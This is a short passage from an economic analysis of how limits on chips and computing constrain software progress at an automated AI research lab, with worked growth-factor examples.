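The example also assumes that software would improve just as fast without new chips. Suppose instead that freezing the stock of chips halved the speed of software progress, because researchers could run fewer experiments. After two years the lab would have only a 4-fold gain in the slower case and a 16-fold gain in the faster one. The new chips would then account for a factor of 16 or 64, rather than 4.

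If labour and computing are complements, the maximum speed of software progress rises in proportion to the computing available for experiments. An automated lab that had reached this limit would need twice as much computing to go twice as fast. It would have to wait for fabs and lithography machines to be built, unless it found a way to learn more from each experiment.
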